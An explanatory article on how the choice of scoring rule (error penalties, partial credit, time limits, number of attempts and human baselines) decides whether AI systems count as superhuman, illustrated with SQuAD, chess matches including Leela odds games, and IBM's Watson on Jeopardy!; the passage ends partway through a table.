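# How the choice of scoring rule decides whether an AI counts as superhuman

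## How a scoring rule can change the winner

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people by giving both the same task and scoring the results. A *scoring rule* is the procedure that turns what a contestant did (answers, errors, time, attempts) into a number or a rank. When the machine scores higher, its makers or the press often call it *superhuman*, or better than humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Most comparisons now use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Sometimes another reasonable rule, applied to the same performances, would have put the human and the machine in the opposite order. This is a *ranking reversal*.

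In January 2018, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), against a human score of 82.304. Alibaba Cloud quoted one of the company's scientists on the "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". SQuAD gives a contestant a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is always a phrase in that paragraph. The two scores are the percentages of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. SQuAD also has a second measure, F1, which gives credit for overlap. If the reference is "in March 1859" and the contestant answers "March 1859", exact match gives zero and F1 gives 0.8. *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* (Wang, Yan and Wu, 2018), the Alibaba team's own paper, reports both measures. The system scored 88.6 on F1 and humans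 scored 91.2, so the same answers that put the machine 0.14 points ahead on exact match put it 2.6 points behind on F1.

Journalists immediately repeated the claim, as in Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The word "superhuman" now appears in policy arguments too. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described models as already superhuman at breaking into computer systems and warned that governments are not ready. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Applying those limits would first require deciding how to score both.

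### What goes into a score

Accuracy, the share of questions a contestant gets right, depends on what the grader accepts as right. SQuAD's two measures differ on this point because F1 gives *partial credit* (points for an incomplete solution). Partial credit can matter much more than it did in SQuAD. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, *The Convention Gap* (2026) compared teams of a person and an AI with all-AI teams. Under strict scoring, where a third misplayed card forfeits the points, the mixed teams averaged 7.2 and the all-AI teams 10.7. Under partial scoring, the mixed teams averaged 12.1 and the all-AI teams 11.7, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A third misplay ended 57% of the mixed teams' games and 26% of the all-AI teams' games, so the strict scores mostly reflected how often a team made that third misplay.

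An *error penalty* takes away points or time for a wrong answer but not for a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists national exams that use one or used to, including India's JEE and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Most AI benchmarks have no such penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

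Speed can count directly, as in *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant must also win the race to the buzzer, or indirectly, through a time limit that changes how well people do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this indirect effect with 960 questions about pictures, each cut down to two options. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the hurried people and 6 beat the unhurried ones. Seven models therefore beat only the hurried people, though their answers were the same in both comparisons. This is not quite a ranking reversal in the strict sense, because the people's performance changed. Readers of most benchmark papers can't check for this effect. Of the 101 papers that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human result and only one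 stated a time limit for its human testers.

The number of attempts also matters. A contestant who succeeds on 30% of independent tries will succeed at least once in five tries 83% of the time, and on all five about 0.2% of the time, so "solved" means very little until the rule fixes how many tries count and how they are combined. Alibaba's result raised a similar problem. The 82.4 came from fifteen separately trained copies of the model, and the system picked the answer with the highest total confidence across them. One copy alone scored 80.4, below the human figure. The human figure did not combine answers this way. SQuAD's creators took one worker's answer as the human attempt and graded it against the other workers' answers, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023; NLU is natural language understanding).

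The winner also depends on the *human baseline*, the human result the machine is compared with. That result depends on who took the test and how the testers combined the scores or answers. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by a British fact-checking organisation, found that SQuAD's workers earned about six cents an answer, with a suggested 24 seconds for each. It quoted the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who said the human evaluation was meant to assess the dataset, "not the humans' abilities". Tedeschi and colleagues found similar practices in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems had passed the human baseline on six of them. On most of the tests, people had answered only 100 questions, in one case 3% of the number given to the machines. One test averaged its workers' scores, while most of the others took a majority vote. One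 paid its workers $3.60 an hour.

### Better than which humans

Averaging and voting matter because "better than humans" can mean at least three things, and a machine may satisfy one but not the others.

The weakest standard is beating the *typical person*, meaning the average or median of whoever took the test, and that group can be unusual. *AgentGA* (2026) describes a system that writes code for Kaggle data-science competitions and reports a figure named "Exceeds % of Human". Its appendix warns that this is only the share of teams passed on an old leaderboard, which mixes casual and partly automated entries with serious competitors. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such samples with estimates for the whole world population. It notes that a model can exceed typical humans and still fall short of the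 best ones.

The chess and *Jeopardy!* matches set out to test whether a machine was better than the best person. More recently, in the online strategy game Generals.io, the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the game's community regards as the best ever. Even with the best person as the standard, sources disagree about which systems are superhuman. One well-known scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans and places both Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo one step lower, at "virtuoso". But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, counts AlphaGo as superhuman in its single domain.

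In its strongest sense, "superhuman" means better than the *pooled best of many people*. Suppose five people take a yes-or-no test and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are fully independent, which is rare in practice, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A machine that is right 90% of the time would beat each of the five but lose to their vote. A more generous kind of pooling counts a question as solved if anyone in the group solved it, a choice that matters for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Genewein and colleagues use the most demanding standard. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010, a comparison nobody could actually run.

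### One set of answers, two winners

Changing one component of a scoring rule can change the winner. Suppose a test has 100 questions. A machine gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A person gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 25 blank. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and an error loses *k* points, the machine scores 80 − 20*k* and the person scores 70 − 5*k*.

| Penalty per error (*k*) | Machine | Person | Leader |
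|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | machine, by 10 |
| 1/4 | 75 | 68.75 | machine, by 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | tie |
| 1 | 60 | 65 | person, by 5 |

The machine and the person score the same when 80 − 20*k* = 70 − 5*k*, which gives *k* = 2/3. Below that the machine leads, and above it the person does. The right *k* can't be determined from the answers alone, because it represents how much harm an error does compared with the good a correct answer does, and that depends on the use. Where someone can easily check every answer, a *k* near zero is reasonable. If people will act on the answers unchecked, *k* could easily be well above 1.

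The effect also appears on real leaderboards, though less cleanly. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight AI coding agents on two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test how well an agent can speed up existing software. When GSO's rule was applied to the results from both, the two benchmarks had different winners in 6 of the 28 pairs of agents. With SWE-fficiency's rule, they had different winners in 11. The agents' outputs were the same under both rules, so the rule accounts for the difference between 6 and 11, though the choice of tasks clearly mattered as well.

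### When an answer is worth the risk

The table assumes that both contestants would have given the same answers whatever the penalty. A contestant who knew the rule would not. Suppose the chance of being right on some question is *p*. Answering earns 1 with probability *p* and loses *k* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). A blank scores zero. Answering therefore pays only if *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to

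*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With no penalty the threshold is zero and a contestant should always guess. At *k* = 1/4 it is 20%, exactly the chance of a blind guess among five options. It reaches 50% at *k* = 1 and 75% at *k* = 3. Kalai and colleagues use the same formula in the other direction. They propose that a benchmark choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the instructions for each question, and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. (Their preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. It should be 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses in its tests of open models.)

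In the worked example, the machine's totals equal the person's plus 25 more answers, 10 right and 15 wrong, a success rate of 40%. The machine wins if the scoring rule makes answers of that quality worth giving, so the two tie at *k* = 2/3, where the threshold is also 40%.

The table probably exaggerates the swing at both ends, because it keeps each contestant's strategy fixed when the rule changes. With no penalty, the person loses nothing by guessing on the 25 blanks, and 10 correct guesses would raise the person's score to 80, equal to the machine's. At *k* = 1, the machine would do better to withhold any answer with less than an even chance of being right. If its weak answers were a batch of 25 with 10 right, dropping them would leave it with 70 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 65, equal to the person's.

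The size of the exaggeration depends on whether each contestant can tell its good answers from its weak ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives the same threshold from a rescaled version of the rule and adds that the rule only provides an incentive; a model may still lack a reliable estimate of its chances of being right. The person might also judge their own chances poorly. Rescoring old answers under a new rule is therefore an approximation, and its error is hard to bound unless somebody recorded the contestants' confidence.

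### When the rule cannot matter

A ranking stays the same under any sensible scoring rule if one contestant *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Suppose the machine had got 80 right and only 5 wrong, and had left 15 blank. It would score 80 − 5*k* against the person's 70 − 5*k*, and lead by 10 points at every value of *k*.

When one record is worse than another on some components and better on none, improving it one component at a time will turn it into the stronger record. If the scoring rule rewards every component, each improvement raises the score, so the weaker record cannot finish ahead. This holds whatever the weights are, so two people who disagree completely about how bad an error is will still rank the two records in the same order.

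In the original example, neither side dominates, since the machine has more right answers and the person has fewer wrong ones. Likewise, on SQuAD the machine leads on exact match and people lead on F1. If the two measures are combined into one weighted score, the machine stays ahead only when F1 carries less than about 5% of the weight.

Kalai and colleagues argue that if a test does not state its error penalty, no language model will be best in general unless it is always correct, because any fixed willingness to guess suits some penalties better than others. One contestant can still dominate another, as the 80-and-5 machine dominates the person, but the argument suggests that dominance will be uncommon among strong contestants with different habits of guessing.

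Dominance also depends on which components are scored. A machine that dominates on right and wrong answers may no longer do so if computing power or time taken is also counted. The Generals.io paper calls its agent superhuman in the sense that it came first in all ten weekly standings during its deployment, came first under every alternative rating the researchers computed, and was ahead of the two strongest humans. Its 32–18 record against one of them is much weaker evidence than its 189–67 record against the other. These results fall short of strict dominance because they cover only the ratings the researchers thought to try.

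## Chess: time limits and handicaps

People and programs have played chess against each other for decades, with time limits from one minute a game to several hours, and in the 1990s the limit often decided who won. Each player starts with a set amount of time, often gains a few seconds after every move, and loses if the time runs out. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, a talk by Regan (2025), classifies games by the time each player gets for 60 moves. A *classical* game allows at least two hours, a *rapid* game between ten minutes and an hour, and a *blitz* game less than ten minutes. The notation 3'+2" means three minutes plus two seconds per move, or five minutes over 60 moves.

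### Kasparov's results at each speed

In 1992 Kasparov, then world champion, played a match of five-minute games in Cologne against Fritz 2, a program for personal computers. He won six games, drew one and lost four, according to *Somr results of computers before 1998* (Young, 2004), a list posted to a computer chess forum.

In May 1994 the chip maker Intel put Fritz 3 into a blitz tournament in Munich with 17 grandmasters (holders of the highest chess title). The Independent's *Chess* column reported that the program beat Kasparov and several other leading players in a day of five-minute games. ChessBase's *Thirty years happy birthday Fritz 2*, an account by the program's publisher, adds that Fritz tied with Kasparov for first place on points from the whole field. Kasparov then won their playoff 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

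That August, Kasparov met the program Chess Genius in the first round of Intel's London Grand Prix, a knockout at 25 minutes a game. According to The Independent's *Summary*, the program won the first game and drew the second, eliminating the champion. Two games are weak evidence of which side is stronger, because a program that wins 25% of its games against an opponent, draws 30% and loses 45% will still win a two-game match 21% of the time. The following year Kasparov beat Chess Genius by the same 1.5–0.5 in Cologne, although the program ran on a faster processor.

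Kasparov later played Deep Blue at classical time limits. In February 1996 he lost the first game after three hours, then won three and drew two of the remaining five (HISTORY.com Editors, *World chess champion Garry Kasparov loses game to computer*, 2009). *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, an eyewitness account, reports that he spent 27 minutes on one move, more than his whole allowance for a game in London. He lost the rematch in May 1997. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), a paper on chess search, counts Deep Blue as the first AI system to beat a world champion at classical time limits.

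| Event | Time limit | Program | Kasparov's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, 1992 | 5 minutes | Fritz 2 | won 6.5–4.5 |
| Munich, May 1994 | 5 minutes | Fritz 3 | lost their tournament game, won the playoff 5–1 |
| London, August 1994 | 25 minutes | Chess Genius | lost 0.5–1.5 |
| Philadelphia, February 1996 | classical | Deep Blue | won 4–2 |
| New York, May 1997 | classical | Deep Blue | lost 2.5–3.5 |

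Programs took games from Kasparov at five minutes in 1992, at 25 minutes in 1994 and at classical limits in 1996. Computers were getting faster over those years, which explains some of the sequence but probably not all of it. Deep Blue, which could evaluate 100 million moves per second, lost its first match by two points, nearly two years after a program running on one Pentium processor had tied for first in blitz. If the crossing is dated by blitz *matches* against Kasparov, this record gives no date, since he won both. As with the hurried viewers in *HumanVQA*, none of this is a ranking reversal in the strict sense.

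### The Elo rating

Working out what a shorter clock costs each side takes a scale of playing strength. Chess players use the *Elo rating*, after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts scores from differences in rating, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A 200-point rating gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 points per game. Over 100 games that is about 76 points, which could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game, the players' ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, Regan puts a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world championship at 2800.

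The formula can also be inverted, so an average score of *E* over many games implies a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)) points. Adding this gap to the opponents' average rating gives a *performance rating*, which is the rating an opponent would need to break even against the player.

### What a shorter clock costs each side

Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compares each human move with a strong chess program's evaluation and converts the quality of play into the Elo rating of players who usually play that well. By this measure, humans play 240 points worse with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move than at classical time limits, and 575 points worse with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. Each figure has an error of about 25 points. His earlier article, *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), estimated the loss at the 15-minute limit as 280 to 290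 points, so the 240-point figure is less certain than the stated error implies.

Some of that loss comes from blunders. Grandmasters make about 5.0 errors worth a pawn and a half or more per thousand moves in classical games, and about 6.9 in rapid games. Time trouble has a larger effect. Regan found that players rated 2000 to 2200 played at about 1540 (±280) when they had three minutes or less left, against 2175 overall. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of three-minute online games, found that extra time helps stronger players relatively more. A short clock may therefore hurt the players a machine has to beat the most. Magnus Carlsen was an exception in the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 world championship, where Regan rated his moves at 2945, above his classical rating, though with an error of 190 points on only three games.

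Engines also play worse with less time. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, includes a match between two copies of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. One copy had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the other had eight times as long. The copy with more time won by a margin worth 218 rating points, or about 73 for each doubling of time. At ten seconds a game, the same eightfold increase added roughly 390 points, or 130 per doubling.

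The gain from extra time shrinks as the search gets deeper. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an engine whose rating rose from 1658 with no search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points, about 41 per doubling. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move the engine looks ahead, so doubling the time adds only a little depth, and the extra depth changes fewer and fewer decisions. A human player examines a handful of lines and spends much of the time checking that the intended move does not lose at once. With less time, the player skips that check.

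Going from a classical game (150 minutes for 60 moves under FIDE's standard limit) to 3'+2" (five minutes) divides the time by 30, which is almost five halvings. Humans lose 575 points over that range, or about 117 per halving. An engine that loses between 41 and 73 per halving drops 200 to 360 points, so the shorter time limit favours the engine by something like 200 to 370 points.

This estimate is rough. The engine figures come from games between engines, which probably overstate how much halving the thinking time matters against people. They also come from modern programs. A 1994 program on a Pentium examined far fewer positions in the same time, so each halving would have weakened it more. At 130 points per halving, an engine would lose as much as a person or slightly more. For the 1990s, then, the game results are better evidence that fast games favoured the machine.

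### Why engine and human ratings do not subtract

The formula that predicts scores from ratings uses only the difference between them, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group leaves every prediction unchanged. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the opponents it was earned against. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, while people get theirs by playing people, so subtracting the best humans' 2800 from the 3544 that Regan's talk lists for Stockfish 16 doesn't give a reliable prediction. The 744-point gap would imply that the engine scores 98.6%, leaving a champion about one draw in 37 games. Stockfish's FAQ warns against comparing numbers from groups with different reference points and calls a rating for Stockfish on the human scale "almost impossible".

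Even within the engine pool, the gap depends on the test conditions. In the project's tests at a minute a game, Stockfish 17 was 164 points ahead of Stockfish 14 in games that began from unbalanced openings. Its lead was 72 points from more balanced openings, because far more of those games were drawn.

Direct games between people and engines could link the two pools, but the results are too lopsided to be informative. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, wrote in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that he was "pretty sure" a current engine would win every normal game against any human, except for perhaps one draw in many thousands. By the formula, one draw in 1,000 games implies a gap of about 1,320 points, and one draw in 10,000 implies about 1,720. Nobody could play enough games to tell which gap is right. The win rate is about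 100% in either case, and it would stay there if the engine gained another 400 points.

### Engines that start without a piece

Stronger chess players have long evened a game by giving *odds*, which means starting without some of their pieces. Joshi notes that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as it would. When it starts a queen down, nearly every move loses against such an opponent, so its search gives little preference to moves that a person would find hard to answer.

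More computing could make an engine worse at handicap play. In Joshi's tests at queen odds against a fixed opponent, an engine with the standard search won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 and 25% at 20,000. Joshi's alternative keeps the opponent's simulated replies imperfect however long the search runs, and it won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three search sizes.

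The other change was that the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero now has networks trained for odds games. In the training games, a network playing a piece down faces one that imitates human play, as a contributor explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Kaufman tunes the resulting programs and runs them on his home computers. Most of the published results come from him or the project, which is a reason for some caution, although anyone can inspect the games on the chess site Lichess.

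The first notable match came in March 2024, when the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version without a specialised network 7–3 at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Later that year a specialised network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 15–3 in an unofficial match, which Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes. These are the main knight-odds results with the specialised networks:

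| Player | Date | Time limit | Score (player–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | 15'+10" | 3–15 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 3'+2" | 2–8 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | other games in the same match | 2.5–1.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | 3'+2" | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | 3'+2" | 2–14 |

Liang's match began at 10'+5", according to Kaufman's (2024) announcement, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Liang won none of the ten games at 3'+2", but won one and drew three of the other four. Four games are weak evidence that longer time limits help the human, but Benjamin's match supports the same conclusion. Benjamin, who had a FIDE rating of 2473, won at an hour a game. The day after that match ended, Caruana, then second in the world, lost a nine-game match 8.5–0.5 to the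 same program at the same handicap. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that the program took one to one and a half seconds per move throughout Benjamin's match. The longer clock therefore gave extra time only to the human. The player matters too, since Lenderman lost heavily at 15'+10".

The gap between speeds is easier to measure at rook odds, where the program starts without a rook. In November 2025 a group of players in Jerusalem, including two international masters (the title below grandmaster), played Leela at these odds with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the program, 8 draws and 5 losses against opponents averaging 2166, a performance rating of 2321. With 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, the same program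 had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. The difference is 588 points, close to the 575 that Regan obtained by a different method. Part of the agreement may be luck, because the two fields were far apart in strength. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, the program's performance rating was 2417, which cuts the difference to 492.

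At queen odds, one extra second per move can decide the winner. In one-minute games with no added time, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings above 3000 for such games. Kaufman remarked that the best players could outscore Leela with one extra second per move, or with two minutes on the clock instead of one. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match at queen odds in very fast games. Nakamura lost at rook odds, 9.5–4.5, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Blass doubted that results at such speeds transfer to ordinary chess, since mouse skill doesn't matter in a long game.

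Kaufman ran a more deliberate trial in March 2026. He offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly at 3'+0". Kaufman then allowed 3'+1", and the program's performance fell by more than a hundred points, though some of that came from the players' growing experience. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so the extra second per move added over a minute to a player's three minutes. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, eventually won the prize with a score of 20–14, and nobody else managed an even score at that limit.

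### The break-even handicap as a measure

A handicap makes the engine's advantage measurable by bringing the score back towards 50%, where each game gives the most information about the gap. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 174/√(*nE*(1 − *E*)) Elo points after *n* games with an expected score of *E*. With 100 games, that is 35 points at an even score and 175 points at 99%. Near 100% the estimate becomes useless, as the figures for one draw in 1,000 or 10,000 games showed.

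The result is an estimate such as Kaufman's after Jerusalem, that Leela without a rook is level with a 2400 player at classical limits. He puts the break-even rating for knight odds at about 2600. If the engine improves, these ratings rise, while its record in normal games stays at practically 100%. Kaufman has also tried to put the handicaps on one scale, on which removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight about 3, a rook 4 and a queen 8.

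Engine developers use time in the same way. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play level with it at ten seconds a game, and about 16 times as long at a minute a game. Measuring the time ratio that makes a match even avoids the problem with drawn games, because that ratio does not depend on the method for converting scores into ratings.

A break-even handicap depends on the time limit. By Kaufman's figures, a rook is the right handicap for a 2400 player in a classical game and for a player above 2900 in blitz, so an engine can be "a rook better than a grandmaster" in blitz but not in classical games. These handicaps are also for an engine tuned to beat people. An ordinary engine with the same strength in normal chess would break even at a smaller handicap.

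A single rating also doesn't predict the program's results against every opponent. Kaufman found that its performance rating rises with the strength of the opposition. It plays as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept. A forum member with a Lichess blitz rating of 2082 sought draws more deliberately. Playing at rook odds with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move, he locked the position with pawns and shuffled his king until the game was drawn. He scored 2.5 out of 14. Against a program performing at 2909, the Elo formula predicts less than one point in a hundred games for him, and his expected score would be even lower on the FIDE scale, because Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ones. Players who know a specific trick can score far above the prediction, as people also did against strong Go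 programs after researchers found a flaw in them.

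## Jeopardy!: a quiz decided partly by the buzzer

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to press a buzzer on almost every question, and only the fastest gets to answer. When IBM's Watson beat the show's two most successful champions in February 2011, viewers immediately began arguing about how much of its margin came from its speed on the buzzer.

### The rules

Each game has two rounds of 30 clues, and harder clues are worth more money. One player picks a clue, all three see it, and the host reads it aloud. When he finishes, a light comes on and the players may *buzz* by pressing a hand-held button. A player who presses too early is locked out briefly. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's own overview, gives the lockout as half a second, while *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011), a New York Times report, gives it as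 about a quarter of a second. The first player to buzz answers. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others buzz.

Players race to buzz in on 57 of the 61 clues in a game. Three of the other four are Daily Doubles, which are hidden on the board. The player who uncovers one bets on it and answers alone. The fourth is Final Jeopardy, the last clue, in which every player bets and then has 30 seconds to write an answer.

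### How Watson buzzed

Watson could neither see nor hear. It received each clue as a text file when the clue appeared on the players' screen, IEEE Spectrum reported, so it could work on an answer while the host was still reading. This took about three seconds on average. Watson received a signal when the light came on, and a mechanical finger then pressed a button. When Watson was very confident, it could press within 10 milliseconds, far faster than a person can react to a light. It took longer when it was less sure. "It sort of wants to get beaten when it doesn't have high confidence," David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff.

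Good human players follow the host's voice and time the press to land just as he finishes, instead of waiting for the light. Markoff wrote that the two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, could sometimes buzz this way with practically no delay. But pressing slightly too soon triggered the lockout, which gave Watson plenty of time to buzz. Watson couldn't hear the host, so it couldn't gain time this way, but it also didn't risk pressing too soon.

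IBM's game-strategy team estimated the net effect of these advantages in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014). They put Watson's chance of winning the buzz when both humans also pressed at about 80% against average contestants, 73% against champions (the 100 players with the most wins) and 70% against grand champions (the top ten). Three equally fast players would each win 33%. The figure for grand champions is probably the least certain, because it is based mainly on practice games against somewhat weaker players.

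### The demonstration and the match

Before the televised match, Watson won 47 of 73 practice games against ordinary former contestants. After improvements, it won 39 of 55 against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

On 13 January 2011, Watson played a five-minute demonstration round against Jennings and Rutter and finished with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400 and Rutter's $1,200. Inside Science reported that none of the three missed a question, so on accuracy alone they tied at 100%. Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity* called timing the decisive factor.

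The match itself ran over two games, with the scores added together.

| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, after the first round | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Game 1, before Final Jeopardy | $36,681 | $2,400 | $5,400 |
| Game 1, final | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Game 2, final | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Match total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

Watson got 11 of the first 15 clues right, according to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies*, then faltered. Heussner (2011), in *IBM's Watson, Brad Rutter Tied After Round One of 'Jeopardy!' Match-Up*, describes one mistake caused by the interface. Jennings guessed the wrong decade for the introduction of Oreo cookies, and Watson, which had not received his answer, gave the same one.

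The second round of game 1 produced most of the lead. Watson was first to the buzzer on 24 of the 30 clues and found both Daily Doubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). The two humans gave five correct responses between them, according to the Associated Press (2011). All three players missed one clue, about an art period, so Watson got at most 24 right.

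Game 2 was closer. CIO Insight's *'New Computer Overlord' Watson Beats Jeopardy Champs* reported that Watson worked out the answers in a category called "Actors Who Direct" but lost the buzz to the humans. Judging by a transcript at MIT OpenCourseWare, the clues may have been too short for Watson. One was just the film title "A Bronx Tale", which a host can read in about a second, and Watson usually needed three. Near the end Watson found a Daily Double. IBM researchers told Markoff that if Jennings had won another important Daily Double, the match might have come down to Final Jeopardy.

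### The confidence threshold

Watson estimated the probability that its best answer was right and tried to buzz only if that probability passed a threshold, normally about 50%. That is the break-even point when a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns.

That figure ignores the opponents' scores, which matter because a player who stays silent leaves the clue to the others. Tesauro and colleagues measured everything in chances of winning the game. Let *G* be the gain from a right answer and *N* the change from not buzzing, which is negative because an opponent will probably score. A wrong answer costs *G* and also leaves the clue to the opponents, so it changes the player's chances by *N* − *G*. With confidence *c*, buzzing is better when

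*cG* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *G*) > *N*, or *c* > *G*/(2*G* − *N*).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between ordinary contestants, they estimated *G* at 3.25 percentage points and *N* at −0.96. The threshold is then 44%, so a player should sometimes buzz with an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Many of the former contestants who played Watson in practice thought even 50% was too low.

Near the end of a game, the best threshold for buzzing can take almost any value. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy. A right answer would have put Watson out of reach. After a wrong answer, the nearest opponent would still have needed to answer the clue correctly to have any chance, just as if Watson had not buzzed, so the best threshold was zero. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports a talk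 in which Ferrucci described a more general adjustment, with the threshold rising when Watson was ahead and falling when it was behind. Tesauro and colleagues say it stayed at the default in the vast majority of positions. On either account, the share of Watson's answers that were right in a given game depends partly on the score at the time, so it is an imperfect measure of what Watson knew.

### IBM's precision chart

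IBM tracked its progress on a chart that plotted *precision*, the share of a player's answers that were right, against the share of clues the player answered. The winner of each of nearly 2,000 past games appears as a dot. The dots form what IBM called the "Winners Cloud", centred on players who answered 40–50% of the clues with 85–95% precision. Jennings averaged 62% of the clues at 92% precision during his 74-game winning streak.

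Watson appears as a curve because lowering its confidence threshold makes it answer more clues with lower precision. IBM's earlier question-answering system reached only 47% precision on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest. By 2010, Watson had about 85% precision while attempting 70% of the clues. On a 2010 slide, IBM Research described Watson as "Now Playing in the Winners Cloud".

However, the horizontal axis measures different things for human winners and for Watson. A human winner's dot counts only the clues on which that player won the buzz, while Watson's curve counts every clue it would have attempted with no one competing for the buzz. Ferrucci and colleagues pointed this out, but it is easy to miss on the chart, where Watson's 70% seems to beat Jennings's 62%.

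Tesauro and colleagues estimated how often ordinary contestants *try* to buzz, whether or not they win the race, by fitting a simulation to the results of more than 150,000 clues. They made similar estimates for stronger players, which allows a like-for-like comparison with Watson. The first two columns below are their estimates for people and IBM's 2010 figures for Watson. The other columns are calculated by multiplying these figures, for a written test of 100 clues on which players may leave blanks.

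| | Attempted | Precision | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestant | 61 | 87% | 53.1 | 7.9 | 45.1 |
| Champion | 80 | 89% | 71.2 | 8.8 | 62.4 |
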